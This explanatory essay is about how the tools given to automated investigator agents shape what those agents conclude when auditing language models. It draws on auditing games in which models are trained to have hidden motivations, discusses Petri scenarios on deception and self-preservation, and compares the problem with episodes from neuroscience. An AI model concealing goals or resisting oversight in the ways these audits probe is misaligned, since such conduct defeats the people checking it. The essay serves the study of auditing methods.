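# How the tools given to automated researchers bias the hypotheses they reach

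## What automated researchers are and how their tools could steer them

An automated researcher is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that plans, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human direction. Some automated researchers study other AI models to find out how a model behaves in unusual situations, whether training left it with a goal it conceals, or what some part of its internals does. The model under study is called the target model. An automated researcher assigned to find what is unusual or wrong in a target model is called an investigator agent.

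The main reason to build such agents is that audits for hidden goals and similar problems take a lot of skilled time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) argues that unassisted people may not keep up as the number of models grows and each audit has more to cover.

An agent can act only through its tools, which somebody else usually picks. Its tool menu is the set of actions and instruments open to it. The worry is that agents tend to reach whatever conclusions the menu makes easy to produce. Menu bias is a shift in an agent's conclusions that is caused by the menu and not warranted by the evidence from the tools.

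### One investigation, step by step

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple investigator agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent is told to work out what hidden behaviour researchers have trained into a target model. It starts with a guess, such as that the target flatters its users. It then picks a tool to test the guess, perhaps one that lets it send the target a mediocre poem and ask for an opinion. It reads the reply, keeps or drops the guess, and repeats the process. A program keeps prompting it to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting the text that the tools return. It must then report ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, which a second language model checks against the right answer.

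A hypothesis can also come from a tool. In one run that Anthropic describes, the agent examined the target's internals and hypothesized from them that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then tested and confirmed this.

Revision should protect the agent from a bad first guess, and sometimes it does. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that works out what kind of text activates a given component inside a model. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the component and 12 matched texts that should not, runs them all, looks at where the hypothesis did worst, and writes new versions, for up to about five rounds. One component was first labeled as responding to expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, every top-ranked hypothesis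 was that it responds to informal French.

Mostly, the people who build an agent choose its tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes agents that select and apply analysis tools as they go. But the agent selects from a list it did not write, and its builders also decide much of what the tools show. For one of their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues picked the 50 prompts to run through the target and the layer of the network to read, kept the 50 strongest signals at each position in the text, and had a language model throw out positions where the signals shared no common theme, so the agent sees only the signals that remain. Some builders give the agent more freedom. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando let theirs work in a general programming environment with standard software libraries, although they still fixed the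 scoring system in advance.

### The tools

Black-box tools use only what goes into the target model and what comes out. The simplest is chat, in which the agent sets the target's standing instructions and exchanges messages with it over several turns. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply and lets the target continue. This can draw out an answer that the target would otherwise avoid.

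Petri is an automated auditor that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A person writes short "seed" instructions describing a scenario. An auditor model then acts out the scenario with the model being tested, inventing users and documents as needed, and a judge model scores the transcript on set dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An investigator agent can then use the transcripts, or summaries of them, as a tool. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and says it has more than 170 built-in seeds.

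White-box tools read or change the target's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Each layer of the model produces one list for every token.

The logit lens shows the agent which next tokens a model would score highest if it stopped at an earlier layer. The model's last step multiplies the final layer's activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, giving the scores $W_U h_\ell$.

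Activation patching is an experiment on a model's internal activations. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves one activation from the first run and uses it to replace the corresponding activation in the second. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that matters for the answer.

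A steering vector is a direction in activation space that pushes the model towards some behaviour. Researchers often compute one by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracting one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this vector $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $h + \alpha v$, and watch what changes.

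A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into parts that people can name. It learns a large fixed dictionary $D$, whose entries are called features, and approximates each activation as $h \approx Dz$, where nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. A person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and those labels are usually what an agent reads.

Two newer tools produce output in plain language. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training these models on about a million examples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists their known faults: they invent things, give vague answers, and can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone.

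Researchers can use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without posing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training favours passages that allow a close rebuild. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, describes the main weakness, which is that the passages sometimes contain false details. In one case, the passage referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the input text. The company's researchers therefore read NLA output for recurring themes and look for independent support before trusting it.

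### Auditing games

Nobody fully knows how an ordinary model behaves, so nobody can say how often an investigator is right about it. To measure this, researchers use an auditing game. One group trains a particular behaviour into a target model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Researchers can then check the investigators' answers against the implanted behaviour.

In one game that Anthropic has used repeatedly, the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor wins by naming the motivation, so listing the habits is not enough.

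A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools. Repeated runs let researchers measure a tool's uplift, which is how much better an agent does with the tool than without it. They also make auditing games the natural place to look for menu bias. But the implanted behaviours are artificial. An agent that finds them easily may do worse on problems that arose by accident in ordinary training, and a tool's error rate may also differ on those problems.

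### Four routes from the menu to the conclusion

The worry that tools bias research predates automated researchers. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described a "law of the instrument", by which a small boy given a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. He argued that scientists likewise tend to formulate problems so that the solutions call for techniques they are already good at. The better-known version, in which everything looks like a nail, comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's *The Psychology of Science* (1966). A related idea is the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a street lamp because the light is better there.

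Both sayings describe habits of people who could, in principle, put down the hammer or fetch a torch. An agent with a fixed set of tools often cannot switch to others, so it could show the same bias even if it had no bad habits. This could happen in at least four ways.

The tools cannot express or test every hypothesis. For instance, the logit lens returns single tokens, but many concepts take several. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism" for a closely related lens. If that lens shows only "photo", the reader cannot tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way.

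Activation patching can miss interactions between places, or sites, in a network if an experimenter patches only one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures this limitation for hypotheses in which the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations at several sites. For two sites, let $x$ and $y$ be the changes that an experimenter makes at each. A cubic in $x$ and $y$ has ten terms. Three of them, $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, are zero whenever either $x$ or $y$ is zero, so single-site patching cannot detect them. The paper therefore gives the undetectable share of the hypothesis space as 30.0%. With five sites, the same count gives 40 terms out of 56, or 71.4%. These results are for idealised connections, and the paper also reports tests in which single-site patching was never exactly blind within the cubic class. In practice, single-site patching is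 therefore probably weakly sensitive to interactions more often than totally blind to them. Still, an agent that can patch only one site at a time has a reason to report that components act separately, even if they interact.

A tool can also present some hypotheses to an agent before others. Anthropic's original set of Petri scenarios included deception, self-preservation and power-seeking, so an agent that starts by reading the transcripts will encounter those kinds of ideas first. This order matters more if agents hold on to early ideas, and Anthropic found that its investigator agent tended to fixate on them. Under realistic conditions, a single run solved the auditing game 13% of the time, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Pooling would help somewhat even without fixation, because more attempts give more chances to succeed, so the increase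 is only a rough guide to how often single runs got stuck.

An agent that can write only 25,000 tokens uses some of them on each tool it tries and on thinking about the result, which leaves fewer for everything else. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something like this in runs that read Petri summaries, which questioned the target about a third as often as runs without them. Computation can also limit tool use. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so reading every activation in a long transcript is impractical. Somebody has to choose which activations to read, and that choice already depends on a guess about where the answer is.

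The least visible way tools can steer an automated researcher is by determining what counts as confirmation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent ranks its hypotheses on seven scores, which measure qualities such as how well a hypothesis predicts when a component activates and whether the activating texts are related in meaning. A steering test, which would show whether the component affects the model's behaviour, is optional and by default doesn't count towards the ranking. A hypothesis can therefore rank first without any evidence that the component does anything. The same seven scores also determine whether a revision counts as an improvement. By that measure, a revised hypothesis was better than the original label for about 80% of features when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet. This is decent evidence that the agent can improve its scores but weaker evidence that its explanations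 became truer, though the French example suggests that at least some did.

The same feature can look excellent or poor depending on which score an agent's tools report. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search an SAE's dictionary for the feature that best matches a concept, an agent using a model called Sol picked a feature for Portuguese. The feature scored 100 for separating Portuguese from other text and 88.75 for steering the model's output, but only 3.97 for how its activation strength ranked against the rest of the dictionary. Human researchers have the same difficulty. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of patching could change the interpretation.

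### Bias and information

A good tool should change an agent's conclusions, so an agent whose conclusions depend on its tools has not necessarily gone wrong. In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, auditors with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Here a different menu led to more correct conclusions, so finding that two menus lead to different answers is not enough to show menu bias. Showing it requires comparing what the agent concluded with what a careful reasoner, who knew how the tools err and what they leave out, would have concluded from the same readings.

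An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent investigates 1,000 misbehaving models, a quarter of which misbehave because of cause A. The only tool available to the agent is a test for A. The test detects A in 90% of cases where A is present (a sensitivity of 90%) and gives a false positive in 20% of cases where A is absent.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
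|---|---|---|---|
| A is the cause | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Something else is | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Total | 375 | 625 | 1,000 |

An agent that accepts every test result reports A in 375 cases, or 37.5%, when the true share is 25%. Of those reports, 150 (40%) are wrong. Although nobody lied and the tool worked as intended, the agent over-reports the one cause its tools can detect.

Yet the test is informative. A positive result raises the probability of A from 25% to 60%, and a negative result lowers it to 4%. Someone who knows the menu and its error rates can also recover the true share of cases from the inflated one, by subtracting the false-positive rate and rescaling:

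$$\frac{0.375 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.25$$

An agent with the same tool and the same readings would show no menu bias if it wrote "A, with 60% probability" after each positive test.

The correction has two limits that are likely to matter in real investigations. It requires the error rates, which people seldom know outside an auditing game. A reader who believed the false-positive rate was 30% would get a corrected share of 12.5%, half the true figure. The correction also doesn't identify what caused the other 750 cases. If 500 of them shared a cause B that none of the available tools could detect, the corrected share would be the same.

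How much this matters for automated researchers depends on which of three views is closest to the truth. The first, which draws on the history of neuroscience, is that methods largely determine findings, so an agent will mostly discover the kinds of things its tools can show. The second is that letting tools guide inquiry is a sound way to make discoveries, since scientists have often got good theories from their tools (an idea called "tools-to-theories"). The third is that an agent's tools influence its conclusions less than the language model's prior beliefs do.

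## The view that methods decide findings: the case from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have changed their methods several times while the brain has stayed the same. If their conclusions changed with the methods, that is some evidence that the conclusions depended on the methods. People who hold this view can point to episodes in single-neuron recording and brain imaging, and to an experiment in which two researchers tried the field's standard methods on a machine they already understood.

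### One neuron at a time

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists investigated what a part of the brain does by lowering a fine electrode into it and looking for a single neuron. Neurons signal in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode outside the cell detects a spike only if it is large enough at the electrode's tip. The experimenter then had to find something that made the cell fire, which in vision research meant showing an animal bars, spots and gratings until the cell responded. Technology Networks, a science news site, compares the studies of the 1950s and 1960s to fishing expeditions.

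This procedure tends to miss some cells. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a lecture from about 2004, Olshausen estimated that researchers studying primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes, had missed 5–10% of neurons because their spikes were too small, another 5–10% because they did not respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fired. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen thought it generous to say that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the population.

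Missing the quiet cells also makes the population look more active than it is. Suppose that firing rates are exponentially distributed with mean $\mu$, as Olshausen assumed, and that researchers notice only cells that fire faster than a threshold $\theta$. They find a share $e^{-\theta/\mu}$ of the cells, and the average rate among those cells is $\mu + \theta$. If $\mu$ and $\theta$ are both 1 spike per second, they find 37% of the cells and report an average of 2 spikes per second, twice the true figure. Recording from more cells in the same way would not correct the error, because the extra cells would also have been selected for firing above the threshold.

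The choice of stimuli also affects what researchers find. An image patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey can take $2^{384}$ forms, so nobody can try them all, and researchers mostly used simple shapes. Olshausen asked whether the standard division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells is real or comes from stimulating the neurons with bars of light.

The standard model of a V1 neuron takes a weighted sum of recently shown pixels and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Olshausen and colleagues fitted a version of this model to neurons in anaesthetised cats, using an artificial pattern to find the weights, and then showed the cats films. The correlation between predicted and actual responses to the films was mostly well below 0.5, although the best case reached 0.786. A correlation of 0.5 means that the model accounts for a quarter of the variation.

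Overall, Olshausen estimated that researchers could explain 30–40% of the variation in the responses of the neurons they had sampled. Multiplying by the share of neurons sampled gives $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, which is the basis for the claim that about 85% of V1's function was not understood. Olshausen and David Field developed the argument in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), which grew out of a book chapter with the same title as the lecture, according to Olshausen's list of publications. The 85% figure is rough because it counts every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained and equates predicting when a cell fires with knowing what the cell is for.

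Recording from single cells also suited a particular theory of perception. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the vision scientist Horace Barlow set out five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to sensation. One is that understanding the nervous system requires looking at interactions between cells, and not at anything larger or smaller. Another is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow also proposed that perceiving something consists of activity in a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word can name. He did not assign a single neuron to each thing perceived, but his proposal leads researchers toward that idea. According to *The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry* (2013), neurophysiologists have been looking ever since for neurons whose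 firing matches specific percepts.

Electrodes plausibly led to this theory, though nobody can rerun history to check. A researcher who records one cell at a time can easily learn which stimulus drives that cell best, but can learn very little about a pattern spread over thousands of cells. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that the old limits on recording still constrain the analyses researchers use. Lindsay supports this with studies of artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit at once. In those networks, the selectivity of single units mattered far less than neuroscientists' attention to it would suggest, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

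Sampling bias in the old recordings may have hidden evidence for Barlow's theory as well as evidence against it. Electrodes tended to miss neurons that stay silent almost all the time, which are just what his dogma about few active neurons predicts. Olshausen lists reports of extremely sparse firing in insects, songbirds, mice and people. Recording one cell at a time probably did more to encourage the theory than the choice of which cells to record.

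Much larger surveys have since become possible. Technology Networks reports on an analysis of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that watched simple images, photographs and short film clips. The analysis found that about nine in ten of the neurons did not work the way researchers had thought. Newer methods also affect which cells get recorded. For instance, a glass pipette that attaches to a cell's surface can record only cells it can attach to, however rarely they fire.

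The labels on a sparse autoencoder's features have the same weakness as the early search for a stimulus, because they depend on which texts somebody tried. A feature that few of those texts activate gets a poor label or none.

### Subtraction, patterns and rest

With brain scanners, researchers were no longer limited to studying one cell at a time. Positron emission tomography (PET) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) track changes in blood flow or blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Both methods cover the whole brain, but each point in the image averages over a very large number of neurons.

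For years the usual way to analyse a brain scan was subtraction. The experimenter picks two tasks that are supposed to differ in only one mental function, subtracts the activity during one from that during the other, and attributes the function to the regions that remain. Hutto and colleagues describe this method, on which simple attributions of function to regions depend, and the objection that those attributions are fatally flawed. Subtraction can in principle show activity all over the brain. But a map that displays only the largest differences shows a few isolated spots, and it's natural to read each spot as the place where the brain performs the function.

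Pattern analysis tests whether the arrangement of activity in a region distinguishes two conditions, even when the total activity does not. Suppose four points in a region respond to shoes with strengths 2, 4, 2 and 4, and to chairs with strengths 4, 2, 4 and 2. The average is 3 both times, so subtracting the averages gives zero and the region appears to respond equally to both. But the responses differ at every point, so comparing them point by point distinguishes shoes from chairs.

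*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) is the best-known early study of this kind. Six people looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures while the researchers scanned an area on the underside of the brain that responds to objects. Each category produced a distinct pattern of activity. The researchers could still identify the category after leaving out the regions that responded most to it, the same regions a subtraction would have highlighted. Even within a region that responded most to one category, the patterns distinguished all the others. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the brain's representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlapping.

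In *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) reported that their results contradicted the prevailing view that particular areas hold the codes for particular kinds of object. They trained a small neural network to classify patterns of brain activity, and it got 83% right on data it had not seen.

So a change of analysis turned a local answer into a distributed one, but the distributed answer was not necessarily correct. The newer analysis had its own bias towards finding information everywhere, because a classifier can exploit any information in the pattern, whether or not the rest of the brain uses it. Cowell and Cottrell trained a single computer model on six of the picture categories and ran pattern analyses on its internal activations. Their results were consistent with the study by Haxby and colleagues and also with a later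 fMRI study that seemed to contradict it. If one system can produce both sets of findings, neither set is enough on its own to establish how the system is organised.

The default mode network is a cleaner example. It is a set of brain regions whose activity falls when a person starts a demanding task. They include parts of the frontal lobe behind the forehead and areas near the midline at the back of the brain. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* recounts that experimenters who used subtraction generally treated rest as a passive null condition. With rest as the baseline, a region that is more active at rest gets a negative value, and a researcher looking for the regions involved in a mental function has little reason to investigate it. But activity in the same regions kept falling across different tasks, which is hard to explain if nothing organised is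 going on at rest.

In 2001 Marcus Raichle and colleagues used PET to study the resting brain directly. According to *Evaluation of Functional Connectivity in the Brain Using Positron Emission Tomography*, they focused on the oxygen extraction fraction, the ratio of a region's oxygen consumption to its blood flow. When a task activates a region, blood flow rises more than oxygen consumption does, so the fraction falls. A low fraction at rest would therefore indicate that the region was already activated in the ordinary sense. Raichle and colleagues argued that the decreases were departures from a baseline, and they called the organised activity of that baseline a default mode.

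Their choice of measure is open to question, since *Oxygen extraction fraction is not uniform in human brain* (Ito, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2023) reports regional differences that complicate using that fraction as a common baseline. But the decreases don't depend on that measure, and other work supports the idea that resting activity has structure. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* describes an early fMRI study by Biswal and colleagues, who took 512 images of a resting brain at quarter-second intervals. Starting from a point identified in an earlier finger-tapping experiment, they found that slow fluctuations there rose and fell with those in other regions involved in movement. Many researchers had taken such fluctuations for noise.

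*Hyperactivity of the default mode network in schizophrenia and free energy* reports that tasks raise the brain's energy use by only 5–10%. Experimenters who subtracted resting activity from task activity were therefore discarding most of what the brain was doing, and a better scanner would not have prevented this.

A tool menu therefore consists of more than instruments. It also includes the comparisons an agent can make with them, the baseline, and which results the display leaves out. (Imaging has other well-known troubles, such as a scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity, the practice of inferring a mental process from an active region, and 70 teams' differing analyses of the same scans.)

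### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Unlike the researchers above, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system for which they could look up the right answer. Their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, takes as its "model organism" the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which is nearly identical to the one in the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and the state of each of the chip's 3,510 main transistors, the tiny switches it uses to compute. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

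They used the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody was playing, so in effect they were studying how the chip starts up each game.

Electrical engineering students learn how a microprocessor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of small internal stores called registers, often by sending numbers through an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead anyone to that description.

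"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first examines the chip's wiring diagram, the kind of map many neuroscientists would love to have for a brain. An algorithm that sorts cells by how they connect, applied to the part of the chip containing three registers, found several "types" of transistor. Some of these groups corresponded to real functions, such as holding a value from one clock tick to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not come close to explaining how the processor works.

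Next came lesions. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain area does from what an animal or patient can't do when that area is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games. That left 186 transistors, about 5% of the chip, whose loss stopped exactly one game. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, presumably through a small slip.)

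If the chip were a brain and nobody had its design, a paper might well report that a transistor in the last group is a "Donkey Kong transistor". *Donkey Kong* really doesn't start without that transistor, so the measurement would be right, but the explanation would be wrong because the transistor performs a tiny step in some general operation that isn't specific to the game.

Suppose a transistor carries a digit from one column to the next in an adder. If *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before it draws its first frame and the other two games don't, removing the transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The same transistor would matter to many other programs. It looks specific to *Donkey Kong* partly because of which games were tested, and Jonas and Kording expected such findings not to generalise to other games. They had a fourth game, *Asteroids*, but left it out because it did not reliably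 produce images. Including it could have removed transistors from the original three games' lists but not added any, and might have created a new list of "Asteroids transistors".

The other analyses went wrong in different ways. To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. Most transistors showed little tuning, but a few were strongly tuned to particular brightness levels, with curves like those of visual neurons. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors whose curves they showed had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning was probably a side effect of differences between stages of the game.

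They then looked at correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were barely correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But when they shuffled the data to simulate independent transistors, the group's joint activity was very different from that in the real data. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons, and have often hoped it would reveal how the neurons interact. It appeared on the chip even though the transistors interact in very simple ways.

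Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that differed between regions and had a spread of frequencies much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to the same averages to estimate which regions influence which. This method tests whether the past of signal $X$ improves a prediction of signal $Y$ that already uses the past of $Y$. It correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. It also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the chip's design could not have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

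The last analysis took in all the transistors at once. If $X$ is a table of every transistor's activity over time, non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two much smaller tables, with no negative entries, such that

$$X \approx WH.$$

Each transistor's activity then becomes a mixture of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used six, chosen by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six tracked the chip's clock, another tracked a second clock signal in opposite phase, and a third tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These findings are true, and a neuroscientist would be pleased to get them from a brain, but knowing that a computer has a clock and sometimes writes to memory explains very little about how it computes.

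The study is good evidence about the tools but weaker evidence about the people who use them, so it doesn't demonstrate menu bias. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, and they described their work as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods. Nobody had to decide what to conclude from the readings alone. A careful neuroscientist might have concluded only that a particular transistor is necessary for a particular game to start, which the lesion data do support.

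### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that the audience split when he presented the work at an MIT workshop. Some people said they had thought of the idea ten years earlier but never got around to it. Others told him he was attacking a straw man.

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, objected that a chip differs from a brain in important ways. Brains have many redundant circuits, so one can take over when another fails. Their connections change with learning, and they have no separate software that runs on fixed hardware. Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* also reports his example of the reverse experiment, in which an engineer's logic analyser, which works very well on microchips, would fail completely on a brain. That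 failure would not count against the analyser, because different machines need different tools.

Sejnowski's objection is a fair warning against concluding too much about brains, but it doesn't fully answer Jonas and Kording. They point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can see and change everything in it. Redundancy and learning make lesions harder to interpret in a brain. Specialisation is the difference that helps Sejnowski most. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, and that studying tuning may be more justified where areas really are modular, though they suspect the modularity is partly an illusion.

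Another objection is that Jonas and Kording lesioned the wrong thing for the question they asked. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that breaking hardware to learn about a game, which is software, mixes levels of abstraction. Damage to a brain, by contrast, often does cause specific losses. According to NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming made the related point that the damaged parts were doing simple jobs whose loss brought the whole system down. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that the lesions could have told them more if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They stuck to whole games because neuroscientists can seldom get an animal to use just one aspect of its brain.

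Defenders of lesion studies also say that critics misdescribe their purpose. According to *From Action to Cognition*, a review of how brain networks reuse their parts, lesion studies mainly help separate mental abilities into components, and finding the brain area for each is secondary. If one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A, then A and B probably rely on different components somewhere in the brain. This is a better inference than "the damaged area does A", but it can still mislead. The same pattern appears in the chip, where disabling some transistors stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling others stops only *Space Invaders*, even though the chip has no separate components for the two games.

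Lindsay argues that the microprocessor is the wrong test bed because artificial neural networks share more properties with brains. They learn from experience, and their units sum inputs from other units much as neurons do. Lindsay also warns that researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with an insight that came from prior knowledge. Lindsay suggests instead using a tool to form a hypothesis about a network nobody yet understands, then running the experiment that would best test it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) makes a similar demand. It defines success as getting a system to behave as desired through small, targeted changes, without replacing the whole system, so knowing which transistor breaks *Donkey Kong* would count for very little.

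These replies have mixed implications for automated researchers. The objection that a chip isn't a brain has less force because a target model is an artificial neural network, but a trained network isn't a hand-designed chip either. An agent can usually choose any input, which lets it isolate a single behaviour, as Jonas and Kording wished to do. But an agent that patches one site and sees an effect on only some prompts has the same kind of result as the one for the 186 transistors, and there is the same temptation to name the site after those prompts.

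### What later methods corrected

The case from neuroscience has a sampling bias of its own, because it consists of episodes that people remember for a conclusion that changed with the method. Counting only these episodes exaggerates the influence of methods, since many conclusions have survived changes of method. For example, studies of brain injuries, electrode recordings and brain scans all place the first cortical stage of vision at the back of the brain, but people rarely mention that agreement when they discuss how tools affect findings.

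The episodes also count against the strong form of the view, that methods simply decide findings, because neuroscientists repeatedly discovered how their methods had misled them. Olshausen estimated how many neurons electrodes had missed while most of the field was still using electrodes. Cowell and Cottrell showed the limits of pattern analysis by running it on a model. A weaker claim fits the record better: methods determine what researchers find first and affect how long a mistake lasts.

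The delay can be long, as in the nearly three decades between Barlow's paper and the study by Haxby and colleagues. Those corrections came from a whole field, in which rival groups had different equipment and something to gain from proving each other wrong. An agent working alone on a single investigation has neither rivals nor different equipment unless somebody provides them.

How much an agent could correct by itself depends on what its builders let it change. The distributed account of object recognition came from a new analysis, not a new scanner, and discovering the default mode network required researchers to take decreases in activity seriously. An agent with access to raw activations and the ability to write its own code could do either. An agent that receives only a list of the strongest labelled signals could not, because the list leaves out the weaker signals and the decreases.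 No analysis could have recovered the activity of neurons that the electrodes never recorded.

More data of the same kind would not have helped the microprocessor study, since Jonas and Kording already had all of it. They thought that a better theory, among other things, might have helped. They write that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. An investigator with that idea would have had a chance of finding an adder using the same lesions and recordings.

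## The view that tool-led inquiry is a sound way to discover things

The idea of looking for an adder in Jonas and Kording's chip would have had to come from outside the recordings. Scientists have often got such ideas from their tools. Defenders of tool-led inquiry see nothing wrong with this, because scientists can test an idea no matter where it came from.

Philosophers of science long paid little attention to where ideas come from. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", in which a scientist has an idea, from the "context of justification", in which scientists assess it. Karl Popper held that discovery was irrelevant to the logical analysis of science and treated new theories as guesses. In *From Tools to Theories*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) argued that some discoveries are more structured than guesses, because scientists model their theories on the tools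 they use for justification.

### How a statistical test became a theory of the mind

Gigerenzer claims that scientists draw new concepts and metaphors from a tool once they use it routinely, and that a community that knows the tool well more readily accepts theories modelled on it. He calls this the tools-to-theories heuristic. His "tools" include methods of analysis as well as instruments, and his main example is statistics.

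American experimental psychologists took up inferential statistics, the methods for drawing conclusions from samples, between about 1940 and 1955. By 1955 more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used them. A popular method was analysis of variance (ANOVA), which helps a researcher judge whether a treatment made a difference. If three groups of patients take different drugs, ANOVA compares how much the groups' averages differ with how much patients vary within each group:

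$$F = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation within groups}}$$

A large $F$ is evidence that the choice of drug matters.

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people work out causes in much the same way. Someone who hears that Mary laughed at a comedian considers whether other people laughed at him, whether Mary laughs at other comedians, and whether she laughed at him on other nights. The person then attributes the laughter to whatever it varies with. By this time about 70% of experimental articles used ANOVA. Kelley's theory drew more than 900 references in a decade.

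The theory also changed what psychologists studied. Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots to find out when one seemed to launch or chase another. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. After Kelley, researchers told people how often various events occurred, because ANOVA needs repeated observations, and concentrated on the one kind of cause that ANOVA handles.

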